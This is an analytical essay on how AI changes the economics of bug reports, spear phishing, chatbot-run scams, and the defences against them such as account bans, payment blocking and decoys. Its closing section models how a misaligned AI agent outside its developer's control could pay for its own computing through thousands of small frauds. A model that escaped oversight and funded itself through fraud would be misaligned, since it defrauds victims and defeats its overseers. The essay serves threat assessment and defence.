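Anthropic paid for much of its own checking, but a person who submits a bug report can leave that to whoever receives it. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data in billions of phones, cars and other devices, used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for reports of real security flaws. AI made such reports very easy to write, so even a small chance of payment made sending one worthwhile. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, said in a talk reported by LWN, a Linux news site, that the share of real reports had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

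If each report took two hours to check, the time spent per real flaw would have risen from 12 hours to between 40 and 60. As with spam, most of the burden fell on the recipients. The maintainers tried requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. The maintainers ended the payments at the start of February 2026.

The worthless reports soon stopped coming, though probably not just because the payments had ended. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that the share describing real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, roughly its level before AI. People from more than two dozen other projects said they saw the same trend, which suggests that the main cause was better AI models.

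The recovery did not return the workload to its old level. The checking time for each real flaw is the time taken per report divided by the share of reports that are real, and better reports take longer to check. Each issue takes hours to days, according to slides from Stenberg's October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An invented function is easy to spot, but deciding whether a detailed and technically correct report describes a security vulnerability or an ordinary bug takes much more work, and AI models are still bad at telling the two apart. Several people may also run the same tools and report the same flaw, so an accurate report can add nothing new.

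Stenberg's *Tag Archives*, a collection of blog posts about AI, gives an example from May 2026. A scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the maintainers found that one was a minor vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false reports about behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

By October 2026, about ten new reports were arriving each day, and Stenberg wrote in his October 24 newsletter that he had spent most of a week sorting them. The maintainers decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explained that this would let anyone help assess them. Stenberg argued in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the maintainers could not ignore AI-written reports because many of them described real problems.

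In November 2026, curl received a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a free Anthropic scanning service that its maintainers had joined. Anthropic rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. Stenberg reported in his newsletter of November 14 that the maintainers had confirmed five of them, or 11%, and considered almost all the others to be just bugs. Bugs are still worth fixing, so most of these reports had some value, but a person had to read them to find out how much. The same batch included 23 findings that Anthropic had classed as ordinary bugs. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that nobody had analysed these nearly two weeks after they arrived.

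## Has AI made the expensive part of phishing and fraud cheap?

A scammer has to reach somebody, win them over and get away with their money. Sending everyone the same message was already cheap in 2008, when hired spam cost less than a hundredth of a cent per message. Writing to people individually, talking with them for weeks and getting stolen money past the banks were all expensive. AI has made personal messages very cheap and is probably doing the same to conversations, but there is much less evidence that it has made stolen money easier to collect.

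### Writing to people one at a time

Spear phishing is phishing with a message tailored to its recipient. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, including Bruce Schneier, tested how well AI could do this. The study came out in 2026, but its emails date from 2024.

The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation for taking part in a study of "targeted marketing emails". Volunteers gave their university and field of work, and the researchers randomly divided them into four groups. The first group got a generic email adapted from real spam. The second group all got the same invitation to join a research project, which the researchers wrote using established persuasion techniques. For the third group, an AI tool looked up each person on the web, then wrote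 and sent them an individual email without human help. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but the researchers could correct them before they were sent.

The generic email got 12% of its recipients to click a link. The researchers' own email and the fully automated ones both got 54%, and the corrected ones got 56%. Each group had about 25 people, so these rates represent 3, 13, 14 and 14 clicks. The true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%, so the evidence that AI matched human experts is much weaker than the evidence that it beat generic spam.

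Of the 24 recipients counted in the human result, 11 got an email in which a formatting mistake had turned a large block of text into one long link. Eight of those 11 clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended.

In a much larger test, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Given only a person's email address, their tool searched the web for it, summarised the results and wrote a message, using small open models on the researchers' own hardware. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote to 100 people by hand, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing.

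| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 volunteers | 7,741 university employees |
| Clicks on generic emails | 12% | 4.1% (human-written), 3.7% (AI-written) |
| Clicks on automated personal emails | 54% | 10.0% |
| Clicks on emails by a human expert | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one for each person) |
| Running cost of an automated email | about 5 cents | under 3 cents |

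(The 10.0% is a share of the emails sent, while the other rates in that column are shares of those delivered. On the same basis it would be 10.4%.)

Czybik and colleagues concluded that personalisation had almost tripled the click rate, but the personalised and generic emails went to different mixes of people. Every personalised email went to somebody with information online, while most of the generic ones went to employees without any, who clicked less often. Among people with information online, roughly 7% clicked on the generic AI email and 5% on the generic human one, so personalisation multiplied clicks by about 1.5 or 2. This estimate is approximate because only about 300 such people were sent each generic email.

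Personalisation hardly helped with the people who had the most information about them online. About 6% of them clicked on a personalised email and between 5% and 6% on a generic one. The researchers found that the models paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details when they had more material. These people may also have been more careful.

### Why one study found 54% and the other 10%

The recipients explain much of the difference. The volunteers in the smaller study had signed up to receive emails and had told the researchers what they worked on. The employees in Braunschweig had received a warning a week before the first email, with instructions to delete anything suspicious. The volunteers clicked about three times as often as the employees on generic emails and twice as often on those written by human experts.

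But they clicked more than five times as often on the automated ones, so the AI models probably mattered too. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best models of 2024. The models in the German study were far smaller, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Current models are much better than any of these, and a criminal wouldn't send a warning first, so a similar attack on a similar university today would probably get more than 10%.

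Spam filters could have lowered both sets of results. Heiding and colleagues discarded or reworded generic emails that filters blocked, and the university in Braunschweig set its filter to let the test emails through. But when the researchers there ran 3,949 of their emails through the filter, it flagged only one.

At 3 cents an email and a 10% click rate, a click costs about 30 cents. Seven minutes of a person's time costs about $4 at the average US wage, or 26 cents at the global average wage used by Heiding and colleagues. At a 24% click rate, each click then costs about $17 or $1.10, respectively. AI therefore saves much more per click where labour is expensive.

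The automated emails also compare well with old-fashioned spam on cost per click. Each cost over 300 times as much to send as a spam message at the 2008 hire price, but it took about 33,000 of Storm's pharmacy messages to bring in one visitor, or $2.64 per click at that price. The comparison favors AI because the university emails went to selected addresses and reached them without trouble. It still suggests that attackers with rich targets can now afford to send personal messages.

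### From clicks to money

Neither experiment measured what happens after a click. The attacker still has to get a password or a payment from the visitor and then turn it into money. Visitors to Storm's postcard site were about 30 times as likely to run the program as visitors to its pharmacy were to try to buy something, so two campaigns with the same click rate can have very different results.

Heiding and colleagues nevertheless estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. Their model multiplies the click rate by the share of clicks that lead to a payoff and by the size of the payoff. They used an industry estimate of $136 for the payoff. They found no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to one, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers, with a low estimate of 0.6%, a middle estimate of 2.35% and a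 high estimate of 7.9%.

At the middle rate, an automated email brings in $1.72 on average. It costs about 9 cents, of which 5 cents goes to computing and internet domains and the rest to one minute of a person's time at the global average wage. An expert's email brings in $1.73 and costs $1.14, nearly all of it for half an hour's work. The profit per email is $1.63 with AI and 60 cents without it, so AI makes each email less than three times as profitable.

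The much larger ratios come from measuring profit per hour. The expert sends two emails an hour and earns $1.20 more than the average wage. The person using AI sends 60 and earns $98 more than the average wage, which makes the ratio about 80. With the highest conversion rate, the ratio is 36. With the lowest, the ratio is meaningless because the expert loses money.

These results depend heavily on the one-minute figure, which was an assumption. The model also leaves out the time spent turning clicks into money, as the researchers acknowledge. If each click took the attacker ten minutes to follow up, the hourly profit with AI would fall from $98 to about $13, because follow-up would take most of the attacker's time. Correcting the emails by hand also cut the estimated hourly profit, from $98 to $40. It raised the click rate by two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

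An attacker also has to build the tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimate would cost $16,120, based on 260 hours of an engineer's time. At the global average wage, the attacker would recover this after emailing 2,832 people at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle rate or 45,860 at the lowest. The researchers also say that AI is more profitable than human experts for groups of about 5,000 people, whatever the conversion rate. This cannot be right at the middle rate, because after 5,000 emails the AI user would still be at a loss and the expert would have made a small profit. Based on the costs in their table, AI becomes more profitable at around 16,000 people.

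All of this assumes that the 54% click rate holds for thousands of strangers. At the 10% click rate found in Braunschweig and the middle conversion rate, it would take about 69,000 emails to pay for the tool. At the lowest conversion rate, each email would bring in 8 cents and cost 9, so the tool would never pay for itself. However, AI can now write much of the software, so the $16,120 estimate for the tool is probably too high.

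The break-even rule gives a more reliable result because it doesn't depend on a click rate or a conversion rate. If a success is worth $136, an expert who spends $1.14 on each email needs one success in 120 to break even, while an attacker who spends 9 cents needs one in about 1,550. AI has lowered the break-even success rate for spear phishing by a factor of about 13, at least for attackers who pay the global average wage.

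### How 14 clicks became an industry figure

Microsoft (2025) stated in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that phishing emails automated with AI had a click rate of 54%, against 12% for ordinary ones, and that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. The endnote cites a November 2024 preprint from the Harvard Kennedy School, evidently an early version of the study with 101 volunteers that produced the 54% figure.

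A reader could easily mistake the 54% click rate for Microsoft's own data. The same report describes the 100 trillion security signals that Microsoft processes every day, and a Microsoft summary put the 54% beside a figure from the company's own monitoring of 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* presented the click rates as a finding of Microsoft's report and said that most of the report's data came from the company's 2025 financial year.

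The 54% click rate that appears to describe phishing around the world comes from 14 clicks by 26 people at or near American universities, who had agreed to receive emails. Microsoft's report and the press repeat the study's figure, so all three count as one piece of evidence.

### When talking to everyone is affordable

In *LLMs and Phishing* (2023), Schneier and Raghavan argued that experiments with phishing emails missed the larger danger. They wrote that scams run by humans are limited by the labour of persuading people to pay after they reply, not by how many reply. That is why, on Herley's account, a scammer gains from a story that puts doubters off. A chatbot can talk to the doubters as well, and it can tell a subtler story that many more people would believe than would fall for a letter from the king of Nigeria's son.

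By Herley's formula, pursuing everyone is profitable when the share of people who would hand over money is greater than C/(G + C). Suppose a victim is worth $2,000 after costs (G). If a conversation takes $20 of a person's time (C), about one person in 100 must be a future victim. If a chatbot does it for 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough.

The table applies this to 10,000 people who answer a first email, ten of whom would eventually pay. The scammer can judge replies with the filter from Herley's main example, which ranks a payer above a non-payer 90% of the time.

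| | Human ($20 a conversation) | Chatbot (20 cents) |
|---|---|---|
| People worth pursuing | about 150 | about 6,400 |
| Victims, out of a possible ten | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| Profit with the best threshold | about $4,200 | about $18,400 |
| Result of pursuing everyone | −$179,800 | about $18,000 |

The human scammer needs the filter. A scammer using a chatbot gains only about $400 by filtering, so they might as well talk to everyone. Most of the six people who were skipped before because they looked like a waste of time would now lose their money.

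Cheaper conversations also remove the reason to send the ridiculous letter. In the earlier example, the more believable letter lost $10,000 because its 1,000 replies cost $20 each. At 20 cents each, it would make $9,800, about twice as much as the ridiculous one. If Schneier and Raghavan are right, scam letters should become more plausible as conversations get cheaper. That change would also be some evidence for Herley's explanation of why the old letters were so implausible.

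The 20-cent figure is the weak point because it is an illustration, not a measured price. Scammers do other work besides talking. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked inside organised romance scams that end in a fake investment, concluded that 87% of the labour was structured conversation that AI could take over. If AI did all of that for free and people still did the rest, $20 of work would fall to $2.60. The scammer could then pursue everyone if one person in 770 would pay. That is a big change, but still far from the one in 10,000 that would be enough at 20 cents.

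The same researchers also tested whether AI could hold such a conversation. In a week-long trial, participants who didn't know which of their correspondents was an AI trusted it more than the humans. They complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of those from human operators. The trial shows that an AI agent can win someone's trust over several days, but not how often it could get them to pay, because researchers can't ask people to hand over their savings.

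Cheaper conversations would also help scammers less if they already have time to spare. Some people who bait scammers for sport think scammers are short of replies. If so, AI would save labour that was idle anyway, and scammers would gain more from better first messages.

### Elaborate cons on ordinary people

Some frauds take so much preparation that criminals used to reserve them for rich targets. In the 2026 Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar describes one aimed at programmers. A company with a convincing website invites someone to apply for a job. The applicant goes through several interviews, signs a confidentiality agreement, and doesn't get the job. Months later, they discover that the company was fake and that signing the agreement had given away their email password.

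Goregaokar, a software engineer on the security response team for the Rust programming language, points out that none of this needs AI, but it was too expensive to do to an ordinary programmer. Suppose the con takes 40 hours of work at $25 an hour and succeeds with one person in 20. Each success then costs $20,000, so the con is only profitable against people with more than that to steal. If AI could do the same work for $20, each success would cost $400, and most people with a job and some savings would be worth targeting.

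AI might also make each successful theft more profitable. Thieves have usually sold or used stolen passwords quickly, before the owners changed them. Patrick McKenzie, the podcast's host, suggests that a thief with unlimited time could read a victim's email for months and strike just after the victim had sold their house. Reading thousands of inboxes this way would take a large staff, but a language model could do it cheaply.

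According to Complex Systems, a version of the fake-job scam hit at least five people in the Rust community within days of Goregaokar publishing an article about it. Someone posing as a Bloomberg reporter also approached McKenzie. These cases show that criminals now put considerable effort into targeting individual programmers, but they don't show how much of the work AI did or whether the effort was profitable.

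High labour costs never protected people with a lot of money from fraud. The podcast describes a woman who, after a series of phone calls, put $50,000 in a shoebox and gave it to a courier. Criminals seem to have carried out that fraud entirely by hand. AI most increases the risk to people who had too little money to justify so many phone calls.

### Getting the money out

Even with a better chatbot, a scammer who has persuaded someone to pay still needs an account in somebody's name to receive the money, and still has to keep it. Banks employ large teams to look for illegal transfers. McKenzie explains in Complex Systems that these teams don't need to catch every one. They make theft harder and try to force the criminal or an accomplice to reveal their identity.

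Money mules provide those accounts, at some risk to themselves, and Herley noted that each can be used for only one or two transfers. Criminal groups put effort into finding them. Microsoft lists recruiting mules in the United States among the activities of one Nigerian group that specialises in stealing from businesses by impersonating people over email. Scammers can avoid banks by demanding gift cards or cryptocurrency, but somebody then has to convert those into ordinary money, usually at a discount. A phisher can also sell stolen passwords and leave the theft to the buyer, who pays less because of the trouble involved.

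Costs that take a share of the proceeds do little to discourage cheap attempts. Suppose a bank stops half of all payments, and mules and launderers keep 40% of what gets through. A victim who sends $2,000 then earns the scammer $600 on average. If each conversation costs 20 cents, the break-even rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 3,000, still far below the one in 100 that a human scammer needed.

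A fixed cost for each theft matters more. If recruiting a mule costs $500 and the mule can make two transfers, collecting the money from each theft costs $250. Stealing $136 at a time would then lose money even if the emails and conversations were free.

The supply of mules can also limit how much a gang collects. A gang with 50 mules can collect about 100 payments, however many people its chatbots have persuaded. If 1,000 victims were willing to pay, the gang would do best to choose the 100 with the most money. Scammers would then be filtering victims again, but for wealth rather than gullibility.

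AI may bring these costs down as well. Recruiting a mule also takes persuasion, so a chatbot that can persuade people to hand over their savings can perhaps persuade others to lend a bank account. But the new mule can still be identified, and the bank can still close the account. These costs come from other people's efforts to stop the theft, so they won't necessarily fall as computing gets cheaper.

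### More attacks, unknown profits

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but otherwise not new. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

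We would expect this if the cost per attempt had fallen, because attackers could then afford to keep trying methods that rarely work. Illicit access to models may lower their costs further by making someone else pay, much as Storm's owners used other people's computers and electricity.

The agency's findings are more about break-ins than scams, and they don't include how much money anyone made. More attempts can bring in less money, and spammers sent more messages when better filters lowered their success rate. Newcomers may also misjudge what they will earn, and most of SpamIt's advertisers made very little.

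## What raises the price of each attempt?

AI can make writing and talking easy, but a failed attempt can still alert a bank, get a computer blocked or lead the police to the attacker. Defenders can deliberately add to these setbacks, and rival attackers reduce the rewards by going after the same victims.

### Succeeding before being stopped

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and with probability q it gives the attacker away and ends the whole campaign. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. Let S be the chance of succeeding before the campaign ends. Then

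S = p + (1 − p − q)S,

which gives S = p/(p + q).

If q is zero, an attacker who can afford to keep trying will eventually succeed. Any risk of detection limits the chance of ever succeeding, however much money or patience the attacker has. The table shows what happens when p is 1%.

| Chance that an attempt ends the campaign (q) | Chance of succeeding first | Average successes for an attacker who never stops voluntarily |
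|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 10 |
| 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.1 |

An agent's chance of succeeding before it is detected depends on how p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, compares with q, the chance that an attempt gives the agent away. An agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 91% chance of succeeding first if only one attempt in 100,000 gives it away. An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts has a 17% chance if half of its attempts give it away.

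Running more copies doesn't raise the ceiling on a campaign's chance of success if detecting one copy stops them all, because the campaign just ends sooner. More copies help if they can finish before anyone reacts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p), 100 simultaneous attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, regardless of how many are detected. If the attempts are made one at a time, each with a 10% chance of detection (q), and the first detection ends the campaign, the chance is 9%.

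An attacker who is detected often loses only one account. If a new account costs $5 and 10% of attempts lead defenders to close one, this adds an average of 50 cents to the cost of each attempt. At a 1% success rate, that is $50 per success, which is small for a fraud that brings in $2,000. Defenders therefore gain much more from recognising that many attempts come from the same attacker than from catching a few more of them separately.

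### Using up a good method

An attacker can also lose a method of attack without being identified. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) models thieves who have discovered an unreported flaw in software that many organisations use. Each break-in might reveal the flaw, which loses its value to the thief once the manufacturer fixes it.

For a thief who robs similar organisations one after another, they calculated that the flaw is worth

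(expected loot − expected penalty) / chance of exposure,

where the loot and the penalty are averages for one break-in. Suppose a break-in succeeds half the time and yields $50,000, and carries a 1% chance of a conviction that would cost the thief the equivalent of $500,000. Each break-in is then worth $20,000 on average. If one in ten exposes the flaw, the thief can expect to make ten of them, and the flaw is worth $200,000.

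In the original case, a thief could spend up to $200,000 finding the flaw without losing money. Doubling the chance of exposure halves that limit to $100,000. Doubling the chance of conviction lowers it only to $150,000, and halving the success rate lowers it to $75,000. A thief who had to spend $150,000 to find the flaw would make a profit in the original case but lose money if exposure became twice as likely.

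Cheaper searches could cancel out that improvement. If a search cost about $20,000, as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD did, the thief in this example would still break even if every break-in exposed the flaw.

Schechter and Smith also considered thieves who use software to attack many organisations at once, before anyone can issue a fix. These thieves can still lose everything if they are detected, because they have to collect and sell the loot. Suppose each additional victim adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of losing it all. The thief then does best by attacking 500 victims, with a 50% chance of keeping the loot and an average take of 250 victims' worth. If each victim adds a full percentage point, the thief does best by attacking only 50, and the average take falls to 25 victims' worth.

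In this example, a thief with software that could attack a million organisations would still stop at 500. But each victim adds much less risk for the thief if all the victims use the same security product, because software that gets past it once will probably get past it again. Schechter and Smith therefore recommended customising defences and sharing information about attacks, so that each break-in makes the next one riskier for the thief.

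### Blocking machines and accounts

Storm's owners mostly faced defences that blocked one machine at a time. In their experiment on the botnet, Kanich and colleagues found that 81% of the 40,864 machines that reported on their deliveries appeared on a shared blacklist of internet addresses that had sent spam. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam. The rest were listed afterwards, with a median delay of 1.5 hours.

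More than three-quarters of the machines that never appeared on the blacklist never reported delivering a message. Fewer than 5% of all the machines both delivered spam and stayed off the list.

Such fast detection didn't put Storm out of business, partly because many mail servers ignored the blacklist and partly because replacement machines were cheap. Around 2011, criminals could buy hijacked computers in bulk for about 20 cents each in Western countries and a cent or less in Asia. If each machine sent 11,000 messages before it needed replacing, a 20-cent machine would add $18 to the cost of a million messages, more than twice what Storm's pharmacy campaign brought in for the same number, while a one-cent machine would add only 91 cents. Blacklisting could therefore have made some machines unprofitable without threatening the whole network.

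Fake social media accounts are similarly cheap. Security researchers bought 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants for about $5,000, or 4 cents each, and used them to help Twitter recognise millions of others. Immediately after Twitter acted, 90% of newly purchased accounts arrived already suspended. Two weeks later, 50% did. The merchants didn't change their prices, so a working account cost ten times as much as before at first, but only twice as much by then.

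Companies that sell access to AI models can also ban accounts and require customers to prove their identity. Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot at 20 cents a conversation, and the provider bans the account after 1,000 conversations. If a new account costs $5, the bans add half a cent to each conversation. If identity checks raise the price of a new account to $500, the bans add 50 cents. To break even, the scammer then needs about one person in 2,900 to hand over $2,000, compared with one in 10,000 without the bans.

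Banning the account after ten conversations would have a much larger effect. Each conversation would cost about $50, more than the $20 of human labour that the chatbot replaced. Identity checks are therefore most useful when the provider also notices abuse quickly.

Scammers can avoid these costs by buying illicitly resold access or by running an open model on their own computers, where no provider can close their account. At most, a ban forces an attacker to switch to the next-best option, so bans matter most when a provider's model is much better than the alternatives.

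### Charging postage for email

Long before Storm existed, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed deterring spam by making senders spend computing time, rather than money, on each email. One of them had returned from a short holiday to find 241 messages waiting. Under the scheme in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), anyone sending an email would first have to solve a mathematical puzzle.

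The puzzle has to be slow to solve but quick to check. In one example, solving it takes ten seconds and checking the answer takes a hundredth of a second. Each puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer can't reuse an answer. Solving many puzzles at once must not save any work either. Friends could skip the puzzle by adding each other to a list of regular correspondents, and organisations with a good reason to send bulk mail could pay a fee instead.

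At ten seconds of computing each, Storm's nearly 350 million pharmacy messages would have taken one machine about 110 years. But Storm had tens of thousands of machines, so each would have needed only about 30 hours.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzles would have to be. They first considered spammers who bought their own computers, which they estimated would each cost at most $1 a day to run. Spammers then charged about 0.005 cents per message, but some had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought prices could return to that level. To stop a spammer from making a living at 0.1 cents per message, each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

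Later measurements from Storm suggest that Laurie and Clayton were too pessimistic. They assumed that about one message in 33,000 led to a sale, while Storm's pharmacy campaign needed 12.4 million messages for each sale. On computers costing $1 a day, a puzzle that took 0.7 seconds per message would have used up all the campaign's revenue.

Their second calculation is harder to rebut because it assumes that spammers use other people's computers. If spammers controlled a million machines, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so the limit would leave ordinary users little room.

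Laurie and Clayton checked this against records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. On a typical weekday, 1.56% of the customers sent more than 240 emails, which is four times the average and roughly the limit that the puzzles would impose. Many people also turn on their computers only when they want to send something, whereas a spammer's machines can work all night. When Laurie and Clayton applied the limit by the hour, it affected 13% of users. Even the easier 43-second puzzle would have affected 5%.

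One possible solution is to require a proof-of-work puzzle only for suspicious messages. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed using existing spam filters to select them. Someone whose legitimate email looked like spam would then wait a few minutes instead of losing the message. But Laurie and Clayton had warned that schemes with exemptions would be complex and fragile, and hijacked machines could still solve the puzzles for free.

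Making senders solve a puzzle as postage would stop the crudest spam but barely affect AI-written phishing, even though automating a scammer's labour doesn't make the puzzles any easier. At $1 a day for a computer, a 346-second puzzle costs 0.4 cents. That is about 500 times what Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per message, but it adds little to the 3 cents it cost to research and write a personalised email at TU Braunschweig. With a 10% click rate, the postage would raise the cost of a click from about 30 cents to 34.

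### Cutting off the payments

A shop that advertises through spam can send its messages from millions of computers, but it still needs a bank to accept card payments. In 2011, researchers traced test purchases and found that three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95% of the spam they studied. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) then examined what happened when the owners of counterfeited brands tried to cut off those payments.

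They explained that a seller can replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of the merchants' revenue for three to six months in case customers demand refunds. A pharmacy program taking $1 million a month would have between $300,000 and $600,000 held back, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account.

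The brand owners bought something from a seller's website to find out which bank the seller was using. They then complained to Visa or MasterCard, which could fine the bank. In all but a few cases, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days of a complaint.

| What the seller did after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank | 36% | 11% |
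| Moved to a different bank | 46% | 69% |
| Accepted no further test purchases | 18% | 21% |

These results show that complaints forced sellers to change banks, but they are weak evidence that complaints closed sellers down. Among pharmacies, the researchers' purchases stopped working for 13% of the accounts with complaints and 18% of those without. Among sellers of counterfeit software, the figures were 38% and 18%, but the 38% represents only six accounts.

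For software, the better evidence comes from the sellers. One wrote on a Russian-language forum that the sun was setting on the business, and a week later someone reported that all the programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues thought this campaign worked so well because it targeted every program and pursued each new account. A bank then had little reason to accept any of these sellers, because it could expect another complaint. In the simple model, this means that one detection threatened the whole business instead of one account.

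The surviving pharmacies began screening their customers. Some telephoned buyers to check their orders, and others asked for identity documents or a prescription. In *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy later described payment companies that shared blacklists of suspected investigators. Screening lost sales because real customers disliked it too. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were going through after a pharmacy started demanding photo identification.

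AI could help a seller fill in applications to new banks or talk to suspicious customers, but it can't easily shorten the months that a bank holds the money. Automation should therefore weaken payment controls less than it weakens defences that rely on wasting an attacker's labour. Payment controls work best against businesses that need customers to pay by card. A phisher who steals passwords has no merchant account to close, though collecting the stolen money has its own costs.

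### Wasting scammers' time

The brand owners' test purchases made real customers harder to identify, and scammers face the same problem when people answer their emails without intending to pay. Herley suggested deliberately adding decoys that look like promising victims, which lowers the density of viable targets.

In one of Herley's examples, the share of the population that the attacker catches falls 45-fold when the density drops from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and 3,500-fold when it drops from one in 100,000 to one in a million. Decoys would make the population ten times as large, however, so the number of real victims would fall only about 4.5-fold in the first case and 350-fold in the second. This would also take nine decoys for every real person, which is hardly practical for everyone on the internet.

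Defenders need fewer decoys if the decoys reply to scam emails, because they only have to outnumber the real people who reply. In the earlier example, a scammer spent $2,000 on 100 conversations and made a $3,000 profit from one $5,000 payment. Adding 150 decoys that the scammer can't tell from real prospects would raise the cost of the conversations to $5,000 and eliminate the profit. If a chatbot played the decoys at 20 cents a conversation, the defenders would spend only $30.

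The trial in *Fraudsters target the elderly* showed that programs can do this work. But defenders lose most of their advantage if the scammer also uses a chatbot. If each side pays 20 cents a conversation, eliminating the scammer's $4,980 profit takes 24,900 decoys, which cost the defenders the same amount.

Decoys might still help identify the bank accounts scammers use, which banks could then close. That would achieve much more than keeping a chatbot busy for another week.

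### Competing for the same victims

Attackers also make phishing harder for one another. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to fishing in waters open to anyone. Every phisher takes money from the same pool of potential victims, and someone who has just lost money is likely to be more careful afterwards. Phishers have no reason to hold back, because others would take whatever they left.

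Suppose ten phishers can make $90 a day each, and every additional phisher lowers everyone's income by $1 a day. People join until phishing pays no better than their other options. If those pay $40 a day, there will be 60 phishers making a total of $2,400 a day. Now suppose new software makes phishing easy enough for people whose other options pay only $10 a day. The number of phishers rises to 90, but their total income falls to $900 a day, so each dollar takes four times as much work.

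Herley and Florêncio concluded that easier phishing lowers total revenue, and that a growing number of phishing emails is a sign of failure. According to Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, they estimated that the average phisher makes hundreds of dollars a year, not thousands. A few phishers could still do very well, and stories about them would keep attracting newcomers.

The conclusion about total revenue holds only if there are already too many phishers. If people's other options had paid $80 a day, 20 phishers would have taken $1,600 in total. If those options had paid $60, another 20 would have joined and the total would have risen to $2,400. Herley and Florêncio assumed that phishing was past the point where total revenue peaks, but they didn't try to measure the size of the pool.

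AI may enlarge the pool as well as make phishing easier, because better messages can fool people who would have ignored the old ones. Suppose AI doubled what each phisher could earn for any given number of competitors. If phishers could earn $10 a day doing something else, there would be 95 of them taking $950 a day in total. That is only slightly more than before, because newcomers would compete away nearly all of the gain.

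This takes time, however. The first people to use the new software could still earn what phishing paid before, with much less effort, until enough others had copied them.

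## Could a misaligned AI agent get by on rare successes?

A misaligned agent might try to get money or computing power, copy itself beyond its developer's reach, or just complete its task by unauthorised means. Its plan largely determines whether it could fail most of the time and still achieve its goal.

Five questions help in judging whether rare successes would be enough for an agent's plan. The first is whether partial gains add up. A scammer who collects one payment in 1,000 tries keeps the money, but an agent that completes nine of the ten steps towards an escape may gain nothing. The second is whether there are many targets, so that the agent can give up on the ones that resist. The third is whether failures go unnoticed or each one puts somebody on guard. The fourth is whether the agent can tell when it has succeeded, and the fifth is who pays for the computing.

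| | Small frauds | One well-defended target | A month-long plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do partial gains add up? | Yes | Rarely | If the agent can save finished work |
| Are there many targets? | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Are failures quiet? | Mostly | No | Some are |
| Is success easy to recognise? | Yes, money arrives | Usually | Often only at the end |
| Who pays for the computing? | The victims, once it works | Often the developer | Whoever runs the agent, or the agent itself |

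### Small frauds to pay for computing

An agent running outside its developer's control has to buy or steal computing power. Suppose it needs $12,700 a month to run around the clock and raises the money through fraud. Each conversation costs it another 20 cents, one person in 1,000 pays, and the agent keeps an average of $600 from each payment. Finding each victim costs $200, which leaves $400, so the agent can cover its costs with 32 victims a month even though 99.9% of its conversations fail.

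As with human scammers, collecting the money could be the harder part. If the agent also has to spend $250 on money mules for each theft, it keeps $150 and needs 85 victims a month. An agent has no legal identity and can't walk into a bank, so its costs might well be higher than a criminal's. It could lower its costs by running on hijacked machines, as Storm did.

A short time horizon is little protection against this plan. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because it considers a task long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. An agent that would almost certainly fail at a month-long project might therefore manage a month of short frauds. It would still need to keep its accounts open and remember who owes it what, but most mistakes would lose it only one victim.

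### One well-defended target

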